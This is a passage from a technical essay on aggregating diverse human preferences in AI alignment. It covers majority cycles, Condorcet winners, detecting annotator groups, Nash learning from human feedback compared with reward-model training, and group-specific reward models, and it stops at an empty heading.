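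For prompts on which a diverse group of annotators disagrees, a reasonable estimate is:

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triads that are cyclic | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Four-response prompts with a cycle | 0.3% | 3% | 9% |
| Four-response prompts with no Condorcet winner | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |

The low end is the rate to expect if people's preferences among AI responses are about as orderly as their preferences among parties and films. The high end is about half of the 6.25% of triads that would be cyclic if every possible mix of the six rankings were equally common, because the designers' panels had a little over half as many cycles as random ones. The best guess is slightly above the table's highest rate for a large group, since testers would pick prompts on which annotators disagree, while elections and film ratings include many easy choices.

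All these figures assume that annotators are individually consistent and that the responses are clearly different. The lower two rows also assume that cycles cluster within prompts as they do under random ranking. In general, the share of four-response prompts with a cycle can be two to four times the share of triads that are cyclic.

The range is a judgment rather than a confidence interval. Its upper end is 30 times its lower end, and the only AI data behind it are judgments of images, most made by ten designers or ten crowdworkers. One well-designed study could narrow it considerably. If 101 annotators judged all six pairs among four responses, each prompt would take 606 comparisons, so a dataset with as many comparisons as Community Alignment could cover 385 prompts. About one of those prompts would have a cycle in the population if the true rate were at the low end of the range, and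 about 35 would if it were at the high end.

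## Why strong disagreement often produces no cycle

Annotators can disagree strongly and still produce a low cycle rate. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A, the majority ranking matches the larger bloc's, so there is no cycle. The same happens with any number of responses, and with a split as close as 51 to 49.

The 60/40 population has more disagreement than some populations that have a cycle. Two annotators drawn at random from it disagree on a given pair 48% of the time. In a population divided equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which has a cycle, two random annotators disagree 44% of the time.

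*Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) calls two people with exactly opposite rankings a reversal pair. Their preferences cancel out in every comparison between two options. A voting rule satisfies Neutral Reversal, an axiom the paper credits to Donald Saari, if adding a reversal pair never changes its result. Adding such a pair also never changes the number of majority cycles. For example, adding a thousand copies of the same reversal pair to a small panel would split it almost evenly into two opposing camps without changing the number of cycles.

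### What a cycle requires

If consistent annotators produce a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they must include at least one person with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. This follows from the earlier argument about overlapping majorities, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the same proof.

The sizes of the blocs are limited too. Let x be the combined share of annotators who hold one of the three rotating rankings. Each of those rankings agrees with two of the cycle's three preferences, and each of the other three possible rankings agrees with one. The shares of annotators supporting the three preferences therefore add up to

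2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x

In a cycle, each of these shares is above 1/2, so their sum is above 3/2 and x must be above 1/2. But no single ranking can have half the annotators. If half held ABC, they would prefer A to C, and C could not have a majority over A.

Within these limits, the blocs can vary a lot in size. If the other annotators are spread evenly over the remaining three rankings, three rotating blocs of about 17% each are enough. One bloc can even be a single person when the other two are equal. Among 101 annotators, if 50 rank the options ABC, 50 BCA and one CAB, then A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

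If everyone holds one of the three rotating rankings, the narrowest majority margin is 1 minus twice the largest group's share. The margin falls to zero when that group reaches half the population, so all three groups can be present without producing a cycle.

### Do low cycle rates rule out factions in TASTE?

Zhu and colleagues used cycle rates to study why the designers in TASTE disagreed. If the designers share a weak common ranking and depart from it at random, cycles should be rarer than among random raters. If the designers belong to factions with consistent but unrelated rankings, the researchers argued, cycles should be more common. All nine criteria had cycle rates below the 21.1% expected from random raters, so they concluded that there were no factions. They recommended a single pooled model, arguing that a mixture of models would have "no factional structure to recover".

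Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that a population with a shared ranking has no majority cycles if every choice compares the two items' fixed scores, each with independent noise added from the same distribution. Small panels drawn from such a population will still sometimes produce cycles by chance.

The prediction for factions holds only if their rankings rotate. The table shows how often five designers would produce a cycle among four images if each followed a faction's ranking exactly:

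| How the five designers divide | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Three against two, with opposite rankings | 0% |
| Factions of two, two and one, with unrelated random rankings on each prompt | 17.0% |
| No factions, all five ranking at random | 21.1% |
| Factions of two, two and one, with rotating rankings of three of the images | 100% |

With two opposed factions, the larger one decides every pair, so there are no cycles. Even three unrelated factions produce fewer cycles than random raters do, because any two outvote the third and a panel of five then behaves like three random voters. TASTE's low cycle rates are good evidence against rotating factions of similar size, but two opposed factions would also produce low rates.

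Zhu and colleagues also reported the average size of the majority and the rank correlation between designers. Both follow from how the five designers' votes split on each pair. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. They therefore did not form two completely opposed groups of three and two, since every vote would then have been 3–2.

Partly opposed factions remain possible, because the average correlation and majority size can't rule them out. Suppose three designers form one faction and two form another. The factions favour the same image on 65% of pairs and differ on the other 35%, and each designer independently votes for their faction's favourite about 76% of the time. The votes would then split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 in the same proportions as in TASTE, giving the same two averages. This example treats each pair separately, so it doesn't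 predict a cycle rate.

The cycle rate, rank correlations and majority sizes don't depend on which designer cast which vote. Shuffling the designers' names separately on every prompt would leave all three unchanged, but would remove any lasting factions from the data.

Zhu and colleagues also compared named designers. In each cohort, one designer was usually in the pair that disagreed most, and they interpreted this as a single outlier. Their chart gives each designer's average agreement with the other four. A low average could come from a designer who chooses at random, and so agrees with everyone about half the time, or from one of two designers who often agree with each other but rarely with the other three. Agreement figures for each pair of designers would distinguish these cases.

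### How to detect groups

Detecting groups of annotators usually requires knowing who made each choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an anonymous 50–50 vote could come from two lasting camps, from annotators who are all wavering, or from an interface that forces a choice on annotators who have no preference.

Asking the same annotators again distinguishes lasting disagreement from wavering. If annotators belong to two equal camps with lasting views, two people picked at random disagree half the time, but each person always repeats their own answer. If everyone is wavering, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict others. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two disagreement rates is half the variance between people's average choices, provided the repeated answers are independent. A large gap means that people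 differ from one another, but they may not form distinct groups. Offering a "no preference" option shows when annotators would otherwise choose only because they had to.

Asking annotators for their favourite among three responses can also provide evidence of groups with different preferences, even when each person answers only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that two equal groups with opposite preferences split 50–50 on every pair, just as people choosing at random would. But if half the annotators rank the responses ABC and half CBA, nobody's favourite is B, whereas random choosers would pick B a third of the time. If each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and some further conditions hold, such choices are enough to recover the distribution of preferences,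 but they can never establish a majority cycle.

*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a polarization index that can be applied to a single prompt. The index measures how much the voters' average distance from a fitted ranking falls when two rankings are fitted instead of one and each voter is matched to the nearer. Distance is counted in swaps of neighbouring options. The index is 1 when voters split evenly between two opposite rankings and 0 when they all agree. It works poorly on short lists. With three responses, the 60/40 population scores 0.80, but a population spread evenly over all six rankings still scores 0.56, because every ranking is within one swap of either ABC or CBA.

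Stronger tests are possible when the same people judge many prompts. One is to compute how often each pair of annotators agrees and look for two peaks in these rates, a high one for pairs in the same group and a low one for pairs in different groups. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports such a pattern among five people labelling arguments with unstated parts. Three of them agreed strongly with one another, while the other two agreed less with the rest. Agreement varied widely between batches, mainly because different people had labelled them.

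*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by their agreement rates. It sets the number of clusters in advance to the smallest number of annotators on any item, so it returns clusters whether or not real groups exist. Shuffling the annotators' names within each prompt and clustering again can help check whether the groups are real. Annotators in real groups should agree with each other much more than those in clusters from the shuffled data.

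Another test is whether a mixture of several rankings predicts new choices better than one ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested this for language models by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the item pairs and predicting the choices on them. They also fitted a mixture to human judgments about whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured sparing people such as doctors and executives. However, their model draws a ranking separately for each comparison, so these shares do not show that 26% of people hold the second view. To find groups of people, a model must assign all of a person's choices to the same component, as Chidambaram and colleagues' method does.

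### An invented example

Suppose five annotators each rank three responses to each of six prompts. For every prompt, A is a joking answer, B is a clear serious answer, and C is a less clear serious answer.

| Annotator | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC |
| W | ABC | ABC | BAC | ABC | ABC | ABC |
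| X | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC | ACB | ABC |
| Y | BCA | BCA | BCA | BCA | BCA | CBA |
| Z | BCA | BAC | BCA | BCA | BCA | BCA |

No prompt has a majority cycle, even though two annotators agree on only 57% of comparisons on average. The majority side of a comparison includes 72% of annotators on average. The corresponding figures for the designers in TASTE are similar, at 58% and 74%. By Zhu and colleagues' reasoning, the annotators here share a weak common ranking.

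The agreement between individual annotators, out of 18 comparisons, gives a different picture:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 17 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| W | | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| X | | | 4 | 6 |
| Y | | | | 16 |

Annotators V, W and X form one group, and Y and Z form the other. Any two annotators in the same group agree on 16 or 17 comparisons, while any two from different groups agree on no more than eight. Both groups think B is better than C, but one group likes jokes and the other doesn't.

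The prediction test gives the same answer. The majority ranking on the first three prompts is ABC, which correctly predicts 31 of the 45 choices (69%) on the last three. The first three prompts are enough to identify the two groups, whose majority rankings are ABC and BCA. Using each annotator's group ranking correctly predicts 43 of the 45 choices (96%). Two rankings can always fit the first three prompts at least as well as one, but they improve predictions on new prompts only if the annotators keep differing in the same ways.

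Real groups will rarely be this clear, and five annotators give only ten pairs, too few for a reliable distribution. The prediction test also works only if something carries over from one prompt to the next. Here that is the style of the answers. In TASTE it could be the image generator, and in a reward model it is the features of the text.

### What the findings mean for one pooled score

Testing for cycles and testing for groups can give four combinations of results:

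| | No lasting groups | Lasting groups |
|---|---|---|
| **No cycles** | One score can follow every majority, and separate group models have little to add. | One score can follow every majority, but the same people may lose on prompt after prompt. |
| **Cycles** | No score can follow every majority, and there are no groups to model separately. | No score can follow every majority, and the groups may be the cause. |

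When there are groups but no cycles, a pooled score can look successful even if it doesn't reflect the preferences of a large minority. It also cannot measure how much each side cares. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average reward across people. If 60% slightly prefer A and 40% find it unacceptable, the votes are the same as if the 60% cared deeply and the 40% hardly at all.

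Cycles can occur without lasting groups when annotators' rankings are rotations of one another on individual prompts, but the people who agree change from prompt to prompt. Inconsistent individuals can also cause cycles. If there are both cycles and groups, the developer should count the cycles again within each group. If the cycles disappear, a separate score for each group could match that group's majority preferences. Each group has fewer annotators than the full panel, however, so more of the remaining cycles may be due to chance.

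## Training toward the equilibrium of a pooled preference game

When majorities form a cycle, no set of scores can match all of them, so a developer who wants to pool annotators' preferences needs a different target. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, instead trains a policy whose responses the pooled annotators prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time, on average.

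### The game and its equilibrium

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of annotators who prefer the first. The developer can train it on the same comparisons used to train a reward model. Because the network estimates the preference for each pair directly instead of subtracting one score from another, it can represent a cycle.

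Training then becomes a game between two policies, π and π′. Each generates a response to the same prompt, and P(π over π′) is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response from π. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

The worst case cannot exceed 1/2, because the opponent can copy π. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy reaches 1/2. That policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning no opponent beats it on average.

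For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, this equilibrium is a much older idea from voting theory, the maximal lottery. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kreweras introduced it in the 1960s and Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p(y) such that, for every response z,

Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0

where M(y, z) is the majority margin of y over z. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the two are the same. Their proof also covers annotators who are indifferent between two responses, provided they choose at random. Indifferent annotators may tend to pick whichever response they see first, so the developer should randomise the order.

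A developer can solve a short list exactly with linear programming. A language model can generate far too many responses for that, so in practice it learns by self-play. The model generates responses, the preference model compares them with responses from the current or an earlier version, and training raises the probability of those that win more often. In idealised form, each step is

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y over π))

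where η sets the size of the step. If the majorities form a cycle, the policy can go round in circles. A policy that mostly gives A loses to C, so training moves it towards C, then B, then A again. The average of all the policies still approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. But developers normally deploy the last version of a model, not the average of its past versions.

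As in ordinary RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The payoff becomes

P(π over π′) − τ · KL(π, start) + τ · KL(π′, start)

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far a policy has moved and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This regularised game always has exactly one equilibrium.

### A cycle solved by hand

Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, which gives margins of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. In the equilibrium, each response must exactly break even against the lottery:

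- A: 0.30 · p(B) − 0.20 · p(C) = 0
- B: 0.50 · p(C) − 0.30 · p(A) = 0
- C: 0.20 · p(A) − 0.50 · p(B) = 0

The probabilities must add up to one, so the solution is A 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the highest probability because only C beats it, and C loses to B by a large margin.

These probabilities do not match the sizes of the camps. B is the favourite of 35% of annotators, but the model gives it only 20% of the time. Half the time it gives A, which those annotators rank last.

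Changes in annotators' opinions can also affect the lottery in odd ways. Suppose 5% of annotators move from the ranking B, C, A to A, B, C. The camps are now 45%, 30% and 25%, and the lottery becomes A 0.5, B 0.1 and C 0.4. More annotators now rank A first, but its probability stays the same. C gains 10 percentage points, even though the annotators who changed their minds moved it from second to last. If the A, B, C camp keeps growing in this way, A's probability stays at 0.5 until the camp passes 50%, then jumps to 1.

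The equilibrium is therefore a way to avoid losing to any rival. It is not a way to give each camp its share.

### When the equilibrium is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium puts all its probability on one response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If A is the Condorcet winner, a policy that always gives A beats any policy that sometimes gives something else, so no other policy can be an equilibrium. Conversely, if always giving A is an equilibrium, no majority prefers another response to A. Without ties, a majority must then prefer A to each other response, so A is the Condorcet winner.

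When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. It cannot mix just two, because the one that the majority prefers would do better alone. All the responses in the mixture come from the top cycle, a group whose members each beat everything outside it. But the equilibrium can give a member of the top cycle zero probability. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A, all by two to one. All four responses are in the top cycle, but the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero.

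Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without a penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model. They argue that random-voter models with many responses almost never have a Condorcet winner, so the policy will almost always mix several responses. But as explained earlier, when the Luce weights are unequal, the population has a Condorcet winner even if a small panel does not. A mixture that appears only because the panel was small therefore reflects sampling error rather than minority preferences.

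The earlier estimate suggests that about 2% of contested four-response prompts lack a Condorcet winner. If that is right, the unregularised equilibrium gives everyone the majority's response on nearly all such prompts. When 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A, the equilibrium always gives A, the minority's last choice. Fully optimised reward training also produces a single response for each prompt, so NLHF has no general advantage here.

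A language model chooses among far more than four responses, and the chance of a winner falls as the list grows, so mixtures could be more common than the 2% suggests. But many of the extra responses will be near-duplicates, and a policy that alternates between three wordings of the majority's answer doesn't help people who wanted a different one.

The penalty can keep some variety, but how much depends on the starting model. In the regularised equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to

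start(y) · exp(P(y over π) / τ)

With two responses, A and B, and 60% of annotators preferring A, this multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(0.1/τ). The table shows how often the trained model gives B, the choice of the other 40%:

| Penalty strength τ | Starting model gives B 50% of the time | Starting model gives B 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 3.4% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.7% |
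| 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 40% in the first row is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. With the same annotators and penalty, the minority's share is 3.4% if the starting model rarely gives B.

### Where reward fitting and the game disagree

If most prompts have a Condorcet winner, the practical difference between the two methods is that NLHF picks that winner, while a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons on every pair gives the highest reward to the response with the highest Borda score.

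Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, with 60% against each rival. The Borda scores are:

| Response | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares scores B about 0.3 above A and predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% actually do. Training a policy to fully maximise this reward gives B, while NLHF gives A.

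A isn't obviously the better choice. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, but say it can reward bland responses. A developer worried about minorities may well prefer B, in which case the ordinary reward model serves the 40% better than the game does.

The case against Borda is that B wins only because C is on the list. Without C, the reward model would put A first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The result also depends on how many versions of each response the developer samples. Adding three near-copies of A would also put A first. A maximal lottery is more stable, because an exact copy of a response can only split that response's probability. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect the lottery.

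Maura-Rivero and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to choose a favourite colour from red, green and blue. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of several invented populations. One had the same two-to-three split as the five-annotator example from Liu and colleagues, with blue as the Condorcet winner and red as the colour with the highest Borda score. Reward training made the model answer "red" almost every time, while a self-play method made it answer "blue". When the researchers removed green, the reward-trained model switched to blue and the self-play model still answered blue. In a population of three equal camps whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, and the reward-trained model settled on green by chance. These experiments confirm that the training methods reach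 their theoretical targets when there are three one-word answers, but they don't measure how often the targets differ for real prompts.

A simple condition shows what it takes for them to differ. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner among three responses. B has a higher Borda score than A only if

B's margin over C > 2 × (A's margin over B) + (A's margin over C)

So A's lead over B must be narrow, and B must do much better than A against C. In the close Dutch election of 2017, the VVD would have needed to beat GroenLinks by more than 30 votes to overtake D66 on Borda score, but it won by 8.

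Under impartial culture with many annotators and three responses, the Condorcet winner, when one exists, also has the highest Borda score about 90% of the time. The two methods should agree more often when some responses are clearly better than others, since both will usually favour the best one. They tend to disagree on prompts where a narrow majority favours a response that many other annotators dislike, and these prompts matter most for pluralistic alignment.

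A developer may not need a game to find the Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model to majority labels instead of individual votes replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so it comes first even if there is a cycle among the responses below it. In the example above, A wins two contests, B one and C none.

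This works only if the reward model can give each response any score it needs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, such a reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. The researchers allow a small correction to each response's score and look for the smallest corrections that make the scores agree with the majority preferences. When there is a cycle, they drop enough majority preferences to break it, which never affects a Condorcet winner because no cycle passes through it. The corrections cannot carry over to new responses, so the researchers also designed a version that penalises mistakes made when scoring from the features alone. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of human judgments, this version contradicted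 unanimous or majority preferences about 16% less often than a standard linear Bradley-Terry fit.

### An argument that does not need cycles

The best theoretical case for NLHF concerns how much people benefit from the responses, and it applies even if majorities never cycle. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each annotator gives every response a utility between 0 and 1. Annotators choose between responses with some randomness, following a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities:

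P(annotator picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (u(x) − u(y))))

The larger β is, the more reliably people pick the response they value more. A method's distortion is the highest average utility achievable by any policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

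With unlimited data, the distortion of NLHF is exactly

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When there is no penalty for leaving the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward training is at most the square of this number and, with three or more responses, always greater than the number itself:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for reward training |
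|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for NLHF is short. Because the choice probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, straight lines can bound them from above and below. The upper bound is

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y))

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at its centre and ℓ is its average slope out to a utility difference of 1. The bound also holds for averages over the population. At the equilibrium, no policy beats NLHF, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when x comes from NLHF and y from that best policy, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times that of NLHF. This ratio is the formula above. The proof for Borda has to use such bounds twice, which is why the ratio is squared.

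Some loss is unavoidable because votes reveal little about how much people care. Suppose β = 5, 20% of annotators value A at 1 and every other response at 0, and the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every comparison then splits about 50–50. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can tell A from the other responses, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than NLHF.

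The gap between the methods can be much larger when the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose β is again 5 and there are three responses:

| Share of annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C is the best response, but the starting model almost never gives it and the penalty prevents training from changing that, so the useful choice is between A and B. A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.03, and annotators would pick A over B 71% of the time. But if nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are against C, the reward model scores B higher, because B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%. Training then moves toward B. NLHF uses the direct comparison between A and B and chooses A. Gölz and colleagues show that in examples of this kind the distortion of reward training grows exponentially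 with β, while the bound on NLHF's distortion stays the same.

This failure occurs only when annotators compare responses that the starting model rarely gives. A developer who samples the responses from that model would avoid the failure as described, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward training can be in that case.

The bounds are also limited as practical guidance because they describe the worst population rather than a typical one, and they assume that the developer knows the pooled preference on every pair, even rarely compared ones. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can produce any distribution of responses, so it ignores errors in generalizing preferences to new prompts. Nobody knows the right value of β for real annotators, and if it is 10, even NLHF could lose four-fifths of the possible benefit.

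Average utility is also a weak standard for serving a diverse public. If 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and 40% have the opposite values, always giving A produces the highest average, 0.6, but leaves the minority with 0. Gölz and colleagues call satisfying people on average a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment. Their result is a good reason to prefer NLHF to reward training on pooled data, but it doesn't show that either method gives minorities much of what they value.

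### Errors in the preference model

The equilibrium depends on an estimated preference model, and small errors in that model can matter a great deal. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues examines whether game-theoretic methods still pick the Condorcet winner, or at least stay within the top cycle, when the preference data are noisy.

Part of the answer follows from the theorem about single responses. If the preference model gets the majority right in every contest involving the Condorcet winner, the unregularised equilibrium is exactly right, however wrong the estimated margins are. But one reversed majority can change the result completely. Suppose 65% of the population prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 51% prefer A to C. A is the Condorcet winner and C loses to both. If the preference model estimates the last share at 49%, it creates a false cycle, and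 the equilibrium becomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One share wrong by two points | 48% | 3% | 48% |

The model now gives the worst of the three responses almost half the time. The same error barely changes the Borda scores. A's falls from 0.58 to 0.57 and C's rises from 0.42 to 0.43. Reward training is therefore more robust to this kind of mistake, which small panels often make in close contests.

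A penalty also makes the game more stable. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use the same kind of game to choose among AI systems rather than to train one. They show that errors in the margins can move the regularised equilibrium by at most the size of the error divided by the strength of the regularisation, so weak regularisation gives little protection. They also developed a way to estimate the margins with less bias when users have compared only some of the systems. For NLHF, a strong penalty limits the damage from false cycles but also keeps the policy close to the starting model's behaviour.

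### What recent benchmark gains show

Several self-play methods based on NLHF have outperformed standard training on benchmarks. One of the more recent is Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), which trains a policy against a weighted mixture of its own earlier versions instead of a single opponent. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, started from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained it for three rounds, each with new prompts. They compared it with two earlier self-play methods, SPPO and INPO, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the results:

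| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |

MNPO's gains are unlikely to come from better handling of diverse and non-transitive preferences, although Wu and colleagues attribute them to this. To avoid the cost of human annotation, they took the preferences for the main version of MNPO from one existing reward model, ArmoRM. A reward model gives each response a single score, so the preferences it produces for a prompt cannot form a cycle.

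If the preferences come from a single set of scores, fully optimised reward training and NLHF also share a target, the highest-scoring response. The differences in the table must therefore come from other factors, such as how stable the training was, how far each method moved from the starting model or how well its settings suited the task. New prompts and newly generated responses in each round could explain some of the lead over DPO, which developers often run once on a fixed dataset. They cannot fully explain the results of self-play methods in general, because SPPO did worse than the starting model on Arena-Hard.

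Wu and colleagues also trained three policies against one another, each with its own reward model. The policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and between 50.3% and 51.2% on Arena-Hard. This experiment doesn't test majority cycles either. Three reward models that disagree can produce a cycle, just as three annotators can, but each policy learned from its own reward model and not from the majority of the three. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this version isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

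A fair test would give a reward-based method and a game-based method the same prompts, the same number of rounds and newly generated responses in every round. Both would learn from the judgments of a large, diverse panel, and a separate panel from the same population would evaluate the results. The developer would compare the results on three kinds of prompts: those where the Condorcet winner has the highest Borda score, those where it doesn't, and those with no Condorcet winner. If the game-based method's advantage comes from handling cycles, it should gain most on the prompts with no Condorcet winner. An equal gain on all three kinds would suggest that the advantage comes from the training procedure instead.

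## Modelling groups or individuals separately

Even a game-based target gives everyone the same response whenever a majority favours one. To serve the people who lose those votes, a developer has to stop pooling at some point, either by training separate models for groups of annotators or by adapting one model to each person. The four main designs need different information:

| Design | What the developer must know about the annotators |
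|---|---|
| One reward model per known group | A label for each person, such as country |
| Mixture with inferred groups | Which choices came from the same person |
| Model conditioned on the individual | Each user's own past choices |
| Ensemble of rewards | Only how the annotators split on each pair |

### Groups the developer already knows

When annotators' groups are known, the developer sorts annotators by group, fits a reward model to each group's comparisons and trains a policy with each reward model. Each user then gets the policy for their group. This helps only if people in different groups want different responses.

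Chidambaram and colleagues trained a separate model for each group as a benchmark in two experiments with simulated annotators, using DPO instead of reward fitting. In the first, each annotator was British, Indonesian, Mexican or Pakistani and answered 32 opinion-poll questions, picking answers at random in the proportions given by that country's real respondents. Averaged over annotators, the country models predicted 74.8% of choices on reworded questions, and a single pooled model predicted 73.9%. In the second, each annotator had one of three invented personalities and chose the phrases that suited it. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of the population. The separate models predicted 74.4% of choices, and the pooled model predicted 58.0%.

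The same design gained one percentage point in one experiment and 16 in the other, probably because the four countries mostly favoured the same answers, while the opposite personalities never did.

### Groups inferred from the choices

Without useful labels, a developer can estimate the groups and their preferences together. Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, assumes K groups with population shares η₁ to η_K. Since the developer doesn't know which group annotator i belongs to, the likelihood of that person's choices averages over the possibilities:

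P(all choices by i) = Σₖ ηₖ · Πⱼ Pₖ(choice j by i)

Pₖ is the probability of a choice under group k's model. It follows the Bradley-Terry formula, or the Luce model for a favourite among three or more, and a response's score is log(πₖ(y)/start(y)), which compares the group's policy with the starting model. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each group: γᵢₖ = ηₖ · Πⱼ Pₖ(choice j by i), divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups.
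2. Set each group's share to the average of its γᵢₖ, and retrain its policy on everyone's choices, giving annotator i's choices the weight γᵢₖ.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size and an annotator has made three choices. Group 1's model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.336. Group 2's model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.060. The annotator belongs to group 1 with probability 0.336/0.396, or 85%, so their choices get a weight of 85% in training group 1's policy and 15% in training group 2's.

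The procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess, so Chidambaram and colleagues began with a simpler clustering. The developer must also choose the number of groups.

In the poll experiment, the inferred groups predicted 74.2% of choices, which falls between the results for the pooled model and the country models. The personality experiment was harder because each annotator made only one choice. When annotators chose between two phrases, the mixture did no better than pooling, at 58.0%. When they chose among three, it reached 60.4%, about 15% of the way from the pooled result to the result with known personalities. The mixture did slightly worse than pooling for the largest personality group (63.4% against 66.6%).

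These figures make the mixture look somewhat better than it is, because Chidambaram and colleagues scored each group with whichever policy suited it best, as if the developer could always send users to the right one. They also report larger gains in reward margin, which measures how strongly a policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one. But a policy can raise its margin by becoming more confident without being right more often. For Pakistan, the mixture's margin was well above the country model's, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

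### A model that adapts to one person

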